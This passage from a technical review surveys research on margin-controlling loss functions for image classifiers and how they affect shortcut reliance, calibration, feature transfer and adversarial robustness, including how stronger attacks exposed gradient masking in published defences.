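The experiments used Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and gender is the shortcut. Only 1,387 of the roughly 162,000 training images show blond men. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic online comments, and mentions of demographic groups are the shortcut.

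Training used no labels for the shortcut, but one of the two figures in each pair below used group labels to choose settings such as the learning rate (the size of the training steps) and the stopping epoch. For the first figure, researchers chose the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels. For the second, they used only class labels and chose the settings with the best accuracy averaged over the classes. Each figure is the mean of two runs.

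| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.8% / 57.5% | 70.8% / 69.1% | 60.1% / 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2% / 53.3% | 71.7% / 71.7% | 69.9% / 53.4% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1% / 67.8% | 68.0% / 60.0% | 68.8% / 61.4% |
| σ-damp | 79.4% / 70.8% | 78.6% / 74.8% | 69.6% / 65.6% |
| σ-stitch | 81.1% / 76.7% | 75.9% / 74.5% | 67.8% / 66.0% |
| marg-log | 82.8% / 74.2% | 78.2% / 77.9% | 68.4% / 66.8% |
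| Spectral decoupling | 81.4% / 70.3% | 80.5% / 78.7% | 69.9% / 67.8% |

Just Train Twice and Correct-n-Contrast first train an ordinary network, use its behaviour to guess which examples go against the shortcut, and then train a second network using those guesses. With group labels for tuning, they were competitive on CelebA and CivilComments. Without those labels, all four margin-control losses beat them on every dataset.

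Every margin-control loss also had a higher mean than cross-entropy on every dataset, with and without group labels, and temperature scaling could not have produced these gains. These results are the best evidence on real data that changing how a loss treats large margins can reduce reliance on shortcuts.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Each average comes from only two runs, so it can depend heavily on luck. The standard deviation for cross-entropy on CelebA was 9.4 points, so its two runs were at least 13 points apart, and the better one scored at least 79%, about the same as the average for σ-damp. The margin-control losses also had separate settings for each class, because the classes were unequal in size. These settings can shift the threshold between the classes as well as limit the margins, and a lower threshold for "blond" would raise accuracy on blond men even if the network used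 the same features.

Higher worst-group accuracy also does not show that a network uses more features. A network that switched from relying on the background to relying on the bird's body would improve on Waterbirds without using more features. On Colored MNIST, researchers could check which features a network used by removing the digit, but they cannot separate the features of a celebrity's photograph as cleanly.

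### Different baselines for the same dataset

*Gradient Starvation* reports a far larger gain on CelebA, where spectral decoupling more than doubled worst-group accuracy. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 ten times with each method.

| Experiment on CelebA | Cross-entropy | Spectral decoupling | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pezeshki and colleagues | 40.35% | 83.24% | 42.9 |
| Puli and colleagues, group labels for tuning | 72.8% | 81.4% | 8.6 |
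| Puli and colleagues, class labels only | 57.5% | 70.3% | 12.8 |

The two papers report very similar results for spectral decoupling in the first two rows, so their gains differ mostly because their cross-entropy baselines differ. Puli and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate and weight decay could change the worst-group accuracy of cross-entropy by more than 20 points. The baseline also varies between papers on Waterbirds, where Sagawa and colleagues measured 60.0% for standard training, compared with 70.8% in the table above.

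Careful tuning of cross-entropy recovers much of the 43-point gain, so the gain can't be attributed to the change of loss alone. The remaining 8.6 points on CelebA are less than the baseline's standard deviation. The gains of about 10 points on Waterbirds and CivilComments are more convincing, because the cross-entropy results varied by only 2.4 and 0.4 points on those datasets.

Puli and colleagues argue that tuning helps because it imitates margin control. A large learning rate and strong weight decay make training unstable, which keeps the margins from growing. Their best cross-entropy model came from epoch 13 of such a run and had a loss of about 0.4 both on the examples that followed the shortcut and on the exceptions. A loss of 0.4 corresponds to a probability of only 0.67 for the correct class. The run with the lower learning rate had a higher loss on the exceptions than on the other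 examples.

This fits their theory, but large training steps, weight decay and early stopping also limit memorisation. Because being able to memorise exceptions can keep a network dependent on a shortcut, the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

The variant of spectral decoupling that Pezeshki and colleagues used on CelebA penalises the distance of the score from a target, $\frac{\lambda}{2}(\hat y - \gamma)^2$, with separate values of $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ for blond and dark hair. These four settings can shift the threshold between the classes, which further complicates the result. Average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%, so the gain for blond men came with more errors on other images. Group DRO, which uses group labels during training, had almost the same average accuracy (91.76%) and a higher worst-group accuracy (87.78%).

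### Information lost from the last layers

Müller and colleagues found that label smoothing, which lowers confidence, also makes networks retain less information about their inputs, so lower confidence does not always go with broader features. In their plots of the second-to-last layer's outputs, label smoothing packed the training images of each class into tight clusters. Without it, the clusters were broad, and an image's position reflected how much it resembled other classes. Label smoothing removes this information by pushing all the incorrect logits towards the same value.

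The loss of information showed up in distillation, where a small student network learns from the probabilities of a larger teacher. On MNIST, a teacher trained with dropout had a test error of 0.67%, and its student had an error of 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing instead of dropout had a lower error of 0.59%, but its student's error was 0.91%. In a translation task, label smoothing changed more than the network's confidence. It lowered the ECE from 5.6% to 1.9%, and temperature scaling lowered it to 1.8%, but the network trained with label smoothing still translated better.

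Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, tested nine losses and penalties more broadly. They trained eight ResNet-50s on ImageNet with each one, froze the networks, and trained a linear classifier on the second-to-last layer's outputs to recognise the classes of other datasets. They also measured how tightly the classes cluster:

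$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}$$

where $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average cosine distance between images of the same class and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ the average over all pairs of images. A value near 1 means that the images of a class are almost indistinguishable in that layer.

| Training loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation $R^2$ | Car models, frozen features | Pet breeds, frozen features | Average over eight datasets, fine-tuned |
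|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.349 | 60.3% | 92.0% | 86.2% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 54.8% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| Logit penalty | 77.7% | 0.601 | 48.3% | 92.3% | 86.2% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 36.7% | 91.1% | 85.1% |
| Squared loss | 77.2% | 0.845 | 15.3% | 84.7% | 85.6% |

Networks trained with cross-entropy had the lowest ImageNet accuracy, but their features transferred best to most other datasets. The pet breeds were an exception, probably because 25 of the 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. When Kornblith and colleagues retrained the whole network on each new dataset, the choice of loss hardly mattered. The losses had produced similar representations except in the last third of the network, where they clearly differed.

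Cosine softmax allows a direct comparison with temperature scaling. It computes each class's logit by dividing the cosine between the layer's output and the class's weight vector by a temperature, then adding a bias. Since a cosine cannot exceed 1, training at a higher temperature reduces the largest difference that the cosines can create between logits. Raising the temperature from 0.01 to 0.08 increased class separation from 0.236 to 0.770 and lowered transfer accuracy on car models from 62.9% to 25.7%. Above 0.04, ImageNet accuracy stopped improving, but the features continued to transfer less well. Temperature scaling doesn't change the features because it is applied after training, whereas changing the temperature before training can alter them greatly. In this case, the tighter limit on the logits made the features narrower.

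These results are compatible with the gains from margin control because they measure something else. Details that distinguish car models may be useless for ImageNet, so a network can discard them and still use stable features for its own task. The background of a waterbird photograph also varies within a class, so compressing the class might remove a shortcut along with useful detail. However, the results do show that limiting the logits does not always make a network retain more features.

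Training with cross-entropy can also discard detail. Baena, Drumetz and Gripon (2022), in *Preserving Fine-Grain Feature Information in Classification via Entropic Regularization*, trained a network to tell whether people in photographs were older or younger than 36, then tried to recover their exact ages from its features. The error in the ages fell at first, then rose with further training, while accuracy on the two classes stayed about the same. Label smoothing, which acts on the output probabilities, did not prevent this. Adding a term that rewards high entropy in the features, meaning a wide spread of feature values, lowered the error and kept it lower as training continued.

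### Label smoothing and the ranking of errors

Some systems pass an input to a person instead of answering when their confidence is low. In this setting, called selective classification, coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and risk is its error rate on those inputs. Good performance depends on wrong answers having lower confidence than right ones, which calibration does not guarantee.

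In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) varied only the strength of label smoothing. They trained a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer on ImageNet, and another network to label every pixel in street scenes. Label smoothing consistently made selective classification worse, and stronger smoothing did more harm. With risk limited to 1% on ImageNet, all the networks trained with label smoothing had coverage close to zero. In one street scene, networks trained with and without smoothing both mistook part of a pavement for road, but only the one trained with smoothing was highly confident in the mistake.

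Their explanation comes from the gradient of the largest logit. Let $P_{\text{err}}$ be the true probability that the prediction is wrong. Compared with cross-entropy, label smoothing adds an average downward push on that logit of

$$\alpha\Bigl(1 - P_{\text{err}} - \frac{1}{K}\Bigr)$$

With 1,000 classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the push is about 0.10 when the prediction is certainly right and 0.05 when it has a 50% chance of being wrong. Label smoothing therefore lowers the logits of predictions that are likely to be right more than those of doubtful ones, which makes the two kinds harder to tell apart. If the network fitted the smoothed probabilities perfectly, the ranking would not change, but real networks fit some inputs better than others.

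Xia and colleagues recovered the selective classification performance lost through label smoothing by normalising the logits after training, which means dividing each input's logits by a measure of their size. This changes neither the weights nor the predicted classes, so the logits must still have contained information about likely errors, even though the largest probability no longer reflected it well. Label smoothing harms selective classification, but this is not evidence that the network used fewer features.

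### Training directly for diverse features

If narrow feature use is the problem, researchers can also target it without limiting confidence. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained a series of networks on Shah and colleagues' pairs of handwritten digits and vehicles. After each round, the method finds the three input directions with the largest singular values in each weight matrix, which Yunis takes to represent the main features. Later networks may not use those directions. If the columns of $\tilde V$ are all the directions collected so far, each gradient step becomes

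$$\nabla W \leftarrow \nabla W\,(I - \tilde V\tilde V^\top)$$

To see what a network had learned, Yunis swapped either the digits or the vehicles in the test images while keeping the labels. In early rounds, swapping the digits produced an error of nearly 100%, and swapping the vehicles made no difference. In later rounds, swapping the vehicles produced errors above 70%, so the networks had come to rely on the vehicles. They still had close to zero training error, so they could continue to gain confidence. But their error on ordinary validation images rose because the vehicles were harder to recognise than the digits.

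The method did not carry over to larger networks. Yunis trained ResNet-18s on small ImageNet images and used a linear classifier on their frozen features to recognise CIFAR-100 classes. Ten networks trained from different random starting points reached a combined accuracy of 29.8%, and blocking earlier directions gave only slightly more, 30.4%. One network four times as wide reached 25.1%. The networks trained with blocking may have learned the same features again in a rearranged form.

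A penalty on similar representations worked better. It raised the new network's loss if that network and an earlier one treated the same pairs of images as similar. This increased the accuracy to 35.7%. The networks still had to solve the ordinary classification task, and the penalty did not act on their logits. It therefore broadened the group's combined features without limiting output margins. The experiment did not test whether any single network relied less on a shortcut.

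Other recent methods need more information. Yunis notes that Wen and colleagues' 2025 method, which limits the complexity of the last layer, requires group labels, and that Joshi and colleagues' 2025 method starts from a pretrained model.

The gain did not extend to language models. Yunis trained small models on children's stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia. Groups trained with the similarity penalty had a cross-entropy of 7.69, compared with 7.68 for groups that differed only in their random starting points. Rewarding different predictions did not help noticeably, nor did giving more weight to tokens that earlier models had predicted poorly. The penalty made the models' internal representations less similar, but the gradients of their prediction loss remained as similar as before. Yunis concludes that the models satisfied the penalty without changing what they predicted.

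## Adversarial attacks on networks trained with other losses

If cross-entropy training leaves inputs close to the decision boundary, another loss might move them further away and make the network harder to attack. Researchers test this by attacking networks trained with each loss and comparing how many images each network still classifies correctly. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Like the fast gradient sign method, it shifts the input in a direction that raises the loss, but it takes many small steps and brings the input back within the limit ε whenever it moves beyond it.

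A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that none exists, because a better attack might succeed on the same image. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper limit on the network's accuracy against the best possible attack.

### Three losses that seemed to help

Nar and colleagues called their alternative differential training. It applies squared error to the difference between the scores of a positive example $x_i$ and a negative example $y_j$:

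$$\sum_{i,j}\bigl(w^\top\phi(x_i) - w^\top\phi(y_j) - 1\bigr)^2$$

The loss is lowest when every positive example scores exactly 1 more than every negative one, so larger gaps do not reduce it. Two CIFAR-10 classes form 25 million pairs of positive and negative examples, but training on a few per cent of them matched the test accuracy of cross-entropy.

Nar and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network to tell planes from horses. Both losses gave zero training error, and test accuracy was 94.65% with differential training and 93.65% with cross-entropy. PGD fooled the cross-entropy network with small perturbations, but it needed large ones to fool the differentially trained network on most test images. A different gradient-based attack gave a similar result. They plot accuracy under attack as curves but do not give figures for particular perturbation sizes.

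*Gradient Starvation* reports a similar test of spectral decoupling, also with a four-layer network. In *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) removed softmax from training. In each pair of figures below, the first is for cross-entropy and the second is for the alternative.

| Alternative and data | Limit on the perturbation | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD |
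|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral decoupling, CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 92.8% → 92.9% | 30.1% → 67.7% |
| Spectral decoupling, CIFAR-100 | 0.05 | 69.2% → 70.5% | 14.3% → 24.9% |
| Pang and colleagues' loss, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 92.9% → 92.7% | 3.6% → 24.8% |
| Pang and colleagues' loss, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 per pixel | 92.9% → 92.7% | 2.6% → 17.5% |

The spectral decoupling results are hard to interpret because Pezeshki and colleagues do not specify how they measured the perturbation size of 0.05. If it is the largest change to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, it equals almost 13/255. The reported accuracy of 67.7% would then be suspiciously high, since Pang and colleagues measured only 53.9% at 8/255 for a network trained on attacked images. If 0.05 is a Euclidean distance, the gain is more plausible, but the perturbation is tiny. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR image, it changes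 each by about a quarter of one brightness level out of 255. Pezeshki and colleagues also chose the strength of the penalty partly by accuracy under attack.

Pang and colleagues argue that softmax cross-entropy spreads examples thinly through the network's feature space, because it keeps rewarding larger differences between logits. They wanted each example to have many close neighbours of the same class, which they expected to help the network learn robustly. Their loss fixes a centre $\mu_k$ for each class before training and pulls the features $z$ of each example towards the centre of its class $y$:

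$$L = \tfrac12\,\lVert z-\mu_y\rVert^2$$

The class centres all have the same length and are as far apart as possible. The network predicts the class with the nearest centre, and an example's loss is zero when it reaches the centre of its own class.

They also tried to rule out false robustness. They attacked the network through its own loss instead of cross-entropy, then used an attack that needs the network's outputs but not its gradients. As they gave this second attack more queries, accuracy fell from 57% to 37%, close to the 36% they had measured under a ten-step PGD attack. They concluded that the robustness was real.

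### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a network appears robust because attacks get no useful gradient, even though adversarial examples exist. Large logits can cause this. For the earlier classifier with the score $w(x-2)$ and an example at $x = 2.5$ with the label +1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input has size $w/(1+e^{0.5w})$, which approaches zero as $w$ grows.

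| Weight $w$ | Output margin | Gradient size | Input margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.0009 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 200 | about $10^{-84}$ | 0.5 |

The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about $10^{-45}$, so a computer would round the last gradient to zero. PGD would then have no direction to follow, although the example is as close to the boundary as before.

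The same thing happens with many classes. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the gradient as

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

As the probability $p_y$ of the correct class approaches 1, every term of the cross-entropy gradient shrinks towards zero. In a published CIFAR-10 defence, almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero, and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no prediction, allowed PGD to find many more adversarial examples.

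To avoid this problem, Croce and Hein designed an objective for attacks that does not depend on the scale of the logits:

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For a cat photograph with logits 2, 1 and 0 it equals −0.5, and doubling the logits leaves it at −0.5. They compared the two objectives on 43 networks trained to resist changes to individual pixels, using an improved version of PGD. The average accuracy under attack was 54.0% when the attack used cross-entropy and 48.5% when it used the new objective.

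Gradient masking is more likely when a network is trained with a different loss, because standard attacks still use cross-entropy, which may have almost no gradient at the scale of that network's outputs. Ordinary cross-entropy training can also cause masking because it produces large logits, so either network in a comparison can look more robust than it is.

A PGD test can be unreliable even when the logits are small. Even if the gradient is not close to zero, the loss may have many separate peaks around an image. PGD can stop at one of them and miss a higher peak nearby that contains an adversarial example.

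### What stronger attacks found

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences from leading conferences with a separate attack designed for each (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). They chose Pang and colleagues' loss to represent defences that replace cross-entropy. All thirteen defences were much weaker than originally reported, and most gave no more robustness than an undefended network.

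In the network trained with Pang and colleagues' loss, the largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200. This is because the logits are negative squared distances to the class centres, and with ten classes and centres of length 10, the squared distance between any two centres is about 222. Dividing the logits by a large constant lowered accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%, which suggests that their scale accounted for part of the apparent robustness. An attack aimed at the class centres then reduced accuracy to below 0.5%.

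Tramèr and colleagues write that the original paper, by Pang and colleagues, had not tested attacks adapted to the defence. The paper does describe such attacks, but they evidently missed most of the adversarial examples.

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) tested more directly whether lower confidence makes networks robust. They had found that penalising differences between the logits of random pairs of training images seemed to protect a network, and they suspected that it did so by making the logits smaller and so discouraging overconfidence. They therefore penalised the size of the logits directly, which they called logit squeezing, and added random noise to the training images. On MNIST, this combination gave 86.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with about 25% for noise alone.

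In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained their own versions of these networks because Kannan and colleagues had not released theirs. Logit squeezing again appeared to work under the original attack settings, but a more thorough search for adversarial examples from many starting points removed almost all of the apparent robustness. Plots of the loss around individual images showed many local peaks, so in this case small logits coincided with gradient masking.

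Kannan and colleagues also proposed adversarial logit pairing, which trains on attacked images and penalises differences between the logits of each image and its attacked version. Models trained this way had 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under attacks designed to produce a particular wrong class. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reduced this to 0.6% with a longer attack. They attacked the released model, whereas Kannan and colleagues said their figures came from unreleased models.

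The table compares the weaker and stronger attacks. The last two rows give adversarial training for comparison.

| Defence | Data | Limit per pixel | Accuracy, weaker attack | Accuracy, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues' loss | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 24.8% | below 0.5% |
| Logit squeezing | MNIST | 76.5/255 | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| Logit squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 27.0% | 1.7% |
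| Adversarial logit pairing | ImageNet | 16/255 | 27.9% | 0.6% |
| Adversarial training | MNIST | 76.5/255 | 95.2% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 16.0% | 6.7% |

On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing looked better than adversarial training under the weaker attack but worse under the stronger one. Adversarial logit pairing was more robust in Mosbach and colleagues' tests on small images. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 10.7%, slightly above that of adversarial training alone. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether this advantage was real or came from a distorted loss surface.

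The adversarially trained networks also used cross-entropy, so networks trained with that loss can be substantially robust, at least on MNIST. Nar and colleagues object that the decision boundary of such a network may still lie just beyond the perturbations seen in training.

Mosbach and colleagues' results also weaken one of Pang and colleagues' arguments, because they show that the failure of a gradient-free attack does not rule out gradient masking. On MNIST, a network trained with logit squeezing kept 54.1% accuracy under an attack that used only its outputs, but the strongest gradient-based attack reduced its accuracy to 5.0%.

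Label smoothing, which also limits the output margin, did badly even under a weak attack. Kannan and colleagues measured 1.6% accuracy on ImageNet for a network trained with label smoothing, compared with 30.2% for the same architecture trained with adversarial logit pairing.

### Standard tests

Croce and Hein combined two versions of PGD with two other attacks, one of which needs no gradients, into a standard test called AutoAttack. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 classifiers the gap was more than 10 percentage points.

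By 2022, the RobustBench leaderboard had used AutoAttack to score more than 120 defended models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). A standard test makes results easier to compare, but it may miss weaknesses specific to one defence. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic test can replace attacks designed for each defence. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) still listed adversarial training among the few defences that keep any advantage under such attacks.

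Masking can sometimes be detected from reported results, without running a new attack. An attacker who may change every pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 can turn any image plain grey, so no classifier should do better than chance. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that one defence, which combined several networks, had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% on CIFAR-10 at that limit. At a limit of 0.031, their attack cut its accuracy from the reported 57% to below 5%.

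### Differential training and spectral decoupling

Engstrom, Mosbach, Tramèr and their colleagues did not include differential training or spectral decoupling in their re-tests. The original evidence for both methods comes from gradient-based attacks, so it cannot rule out gradient masking.

Logit squeezing is a worrying precedent for spectral decoupling, because both methods add a penalty on logit size to cross-entropy. For logit squeezing on CIFAR-10, Mosbach and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.25 and trained on noisy images, whereas Pezeshki and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.01 for spectral decoupling. A weaker penalty may distort the loss surface less, but only a stronger attack on the same networks could show whether the gain from 30.1% to 67.7% is real.

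Differential training is unlikely to cause vanishing gradients. If positive examples score 0.5 and negative ones −0.5, cross-entropy still gives the wrong class a probability of 0.38, which leaves a clear gradient. The cross-entropy network probably had much larger scores, so any vanishing gradients would have made that network look more robust and understated the benefit of differential training. The loss surface could still have many peaks. The experiment also covered only two classes, planes and horses, and its success may not carry over to ten or a thousand classes.

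### Useful features that are easy to perturb

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explain vulnerability by the data instead of the loss. They define a feature as a function $f(x)$ that turns an input into a number. With labels +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed perturbation $\delta$:

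$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Bigr] > 0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. For example, a faint texture might be more common in photographs of cats than of dogs, and an attacker could add or erase it without visibly changing the picture. Such a feature can be stable in the sense used here, because it also predicts the label in new photographs.

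To test whether networks use these features, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new labels looked wrong, such as "cat" for an obvious dog. A new network trained only on these images classified about 63% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The perturbations must have contained patterns that predict the label in unaltered photographs.

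They also ran the reverse experiment, in which they tried to remove the non-robust features from the training set. Ordinary training on these images gave a network with good accuracy and some robustness. Since the training method was unchanged, this is evidence that the data affect robustness. But they used an adversarially trained network to construct the images, and it may have passed on some of its robustness in other ways.

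If this account is right, training with any loss that rewards accuracy favors the use of non-robust features. A penalty on the logits does not remove these features from the data, so a network trained with one would still be vulnerable. The account also fits the failure of logit squeezing, although that method looked robust at first because of masking.

However, a network need not depend on non-robust features just because they are present. In the clustered data of Min and Vidal and of Li and colleagues, ordinary ReLU networks learn directions that blend cluster centres, and these directions are non-robust features. Networks learned the separate centres instead when given a different activation function or more detailed labels, without a new loss.

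## Calibration and robustness measured in the same networks

If the same pressure in training causes both overconfidence and vulnerability to attack, a network should be worst calibrated on the inputs that are easiest to attack. Changes in training that reduce one problem should also often reduce the other.

### Inputs that are easy to attack

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, estimated the input margin of each test image by searching for the smallest change to the image that altered the prediction. They sorted the images by margin into ten equal groups and compared confidence with accuracy in each group, using one network each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

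Average confidence was higher than accuracy in every group. ECE was generally largest for the images easiest to attack and close to zero for the hardest. ImageNet was a partial exception, because predictions on the easiest images to attack were relatively well calibrated. The researchers suggest that the larger training set reduced overfitting.

This pattern follows partly from arithmetic. Overconfidence cannot exceed the error rate, and networks make most of their mistakes on images near the decision boundary, so overconfidence must be low on the images that are hardest to attack. A stricter test would compare images that differ in how easy they are to attack but that the network classifies with equal accuracy.

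Qin and colleagues then used the distances to improve calibration. They divided the training images into groups in the same way and gave each group its own amount of label smoothing. After every epoch, they adjusted the target probability $\tilde p$ of the correct class, using the matching group of validation images:

$$\tilde p \leftarrow \tilde p - \alpha\,(\text{confidence} - \text{accuracy})$$

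With $\alpha = 0.1$, for example, a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8 would lower the target by 0.01.

| Method | ECE, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2.49% | 6.11% |
| Cross-entropy with temperature scaling | 0.80% | 4.26% |
| Label smoothing, fixed amount | 1.07% | 2.76% |
| Label smoothing, adjusted during training, one group | 1.23% | 2.65% |
| Label smoothing, adjusted separately by distance | 0.64% | 2.27% |

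The last two rows isolate the benefit of grouping by distance. The benefit was small on ordinary images but larger on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, where grouping lowered the ECE of a smaller network from 9.6% to 6.4%. The experiment shows that the input margin helps predict where a network will be overconfident, but not that better calibration moves the boundary away from the data.

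The researchers could not have used confidence to form the training groups, because the network was almost 100% confident on all the training images. The images' distances from the decision boundary still varied enough to be useful, so near-certainty on a training image is a poor indicator of its distance.

### Adversarially trained networks are less confident

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same architectures. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the adversarially trained networks were generally less confident in both their right and wrong answers. Under a PGD attack, the ordinary networks were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

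Grabinski and colleagues define overconfidence as average confidence on wrong answers, so a network can have low overconfidence and still be underconfident when it is right. They write that the adversarially trained networks were consistently less overconfident in this sense but not always better calibrated, especially on unaltered images. On those images, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well in both kinds of network.

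The paper also reports an average ECE of 0.67 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks and 0.19 for the adversarially trained ones. The first figure cannot be ECE in the usual sense. An overconfident network with an ECE of 0.67 would misclassify at least 67% of the images, and ordinary CIFAR-10 networks misclassify far fewer.

Adversarial training may lower confidence because attacked images are harder to fit, which would keep the network's logits smaller. But the comparison does not isolate this effect, because some of the adversarially trained networks had extra training data that their ordinary counterparts lacked.

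Two architectures were much less confident than the rest. One normalises its features and the weights of its last layer, which limits the size of the logits, and the other combines three networks. Both had low confidence with and without adversarial training. The versions without it were not robust, so low confidence is not enough to make a network robust.

### Training for low confidence on attacked images

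Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give an attacked image its original label. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training and Detection*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) instead train the network to have low confidence on attacked images. The target for an unaltered image is still full confidence in its label, but the target for a strongly attacked image is an equal probability for every class. The system then rejects any input for which the network's confidence is below a threshold.

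Adversarial training often fails against perturbations larger than those used in training, or against different kinds of attack. The method addresses this weakness, because a network that learns to assign low confidence to perturbed images in general can reject attacks it was not trained on.

The added robustness comes from rejecting inputs when the network's confidence is below a threshold. If an attacked panda image gets a probability of 0.2 for "gibbon" and less for everything else, the network's top answer is still wrong, but the system rejects the image. Without the threshold, the system would return "gibbon" despite the low confidence.

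Low confidence on attacked images did not make the network much better calibrated on ordinary ones. When Qin and colleagues tested the method, its ECE was 2.37% on CIFAR-10, about the same as the 2.49% for cross-entropy, and 7.95% on CIFAR-100, worse than the 6.11% for cross-entropy.

### Calibration error and curvature during training

Morosini and colleagues trained a small network with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and tracked its expected calibration error (ECE) and sharpness throughout training. Sharpness measures how strongly the loss curves around the current weights in the direction where it curves most. On the training data, ECE and sharpness both started small, rose together, and then fell.

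The correlation between the two over the course of training ranged from 0.63 with Muon to 0.92 with SAM, an optimiser designed to find weights where small changes hardly raise the loss. On test data, it was above 0.95 for gradient descent, SGD and SAM, but 0.15 for AdamW (a version of Adam) and −0.10 for Muon.

Reducing sharpness did not reliably improve calibration. SAM kept sharpness lower than ordinary gradient descent, but training ECE peaked at a similar level. BulkSGD, which removes the most sharply curved directions from each step, lowered peak ECE even though its sharpness sometimes rose into the thousands. Morosini and colleagues therefore looked for a common cause of sharpness and calibration error, and found one in the output margins.

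Once a network classifies every training example correctly, each confidence bin has an accuracy of 1. The training ECE is then simply the average probability that the network gives to the wrong classes. With $K$ classes, this probability for one example is

$$1-p_y = \frac{S}{1+S}, \qquad S = \sum_{j\ne y} e^{z_j-z_y}$$

The largest of the $K-1$ terms in $S$ is $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the output margin. $S$ therefore lies between $e^{-m}$ and $(K-1)e^{-m}$, and $1+S$ is at most $K$. Averaging over the $n$ training examples gives

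$$\frac{1}{K}\,Q \;\le\; \mathrm{ECE} \;\le\; (K-1)\,Q, \qquad Q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-m_i}$$

If there are ten classes and every margin is 10, $Q$ is 0.000045 and the training ECE is at most 0.04%. The average $Q$ also limits the sharpness, as long as the logits do not respond too strongly to changes in the weights. As the margins grow, both the training ECE and the sharpness must approach zero.

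On test data, only the upper bound holds. A correctly classified example with a margin of 10 adds almost nothing to the sum, but a misclassified one with a margin of −5 adds 148. Training ECE can therefore fall to zero while mistakes on test examples keep test ECE high. A ResNet-20 trained with SGD and cross-entropy reached 100% training accuracy and a training ECE of 0.0%. Its test accuracy was 75.2% and its test ECE was 8.1%.

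However, the bound cannot explain how large the test ECE is. Every misclassified example adds at least 1 to the sum, so with ten classes the upper bound exceeds 1 once the network misclassifies more than a ninth of the examples. All the networks in the table below misclassify more than a ninth, so their bounds are above 1, a value ECE can never exceed.

### A loss for margins that survive perturbation

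Morosini and colleagues used this analysis to design a loss called CalMO, which aims to raise the robust margin, the lowest output margin near an input:

$$L = -\log p_y(x) + 0.5\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\bigr) + 0.01\,\lVert\nabla_x m(x)\rVert^2$$

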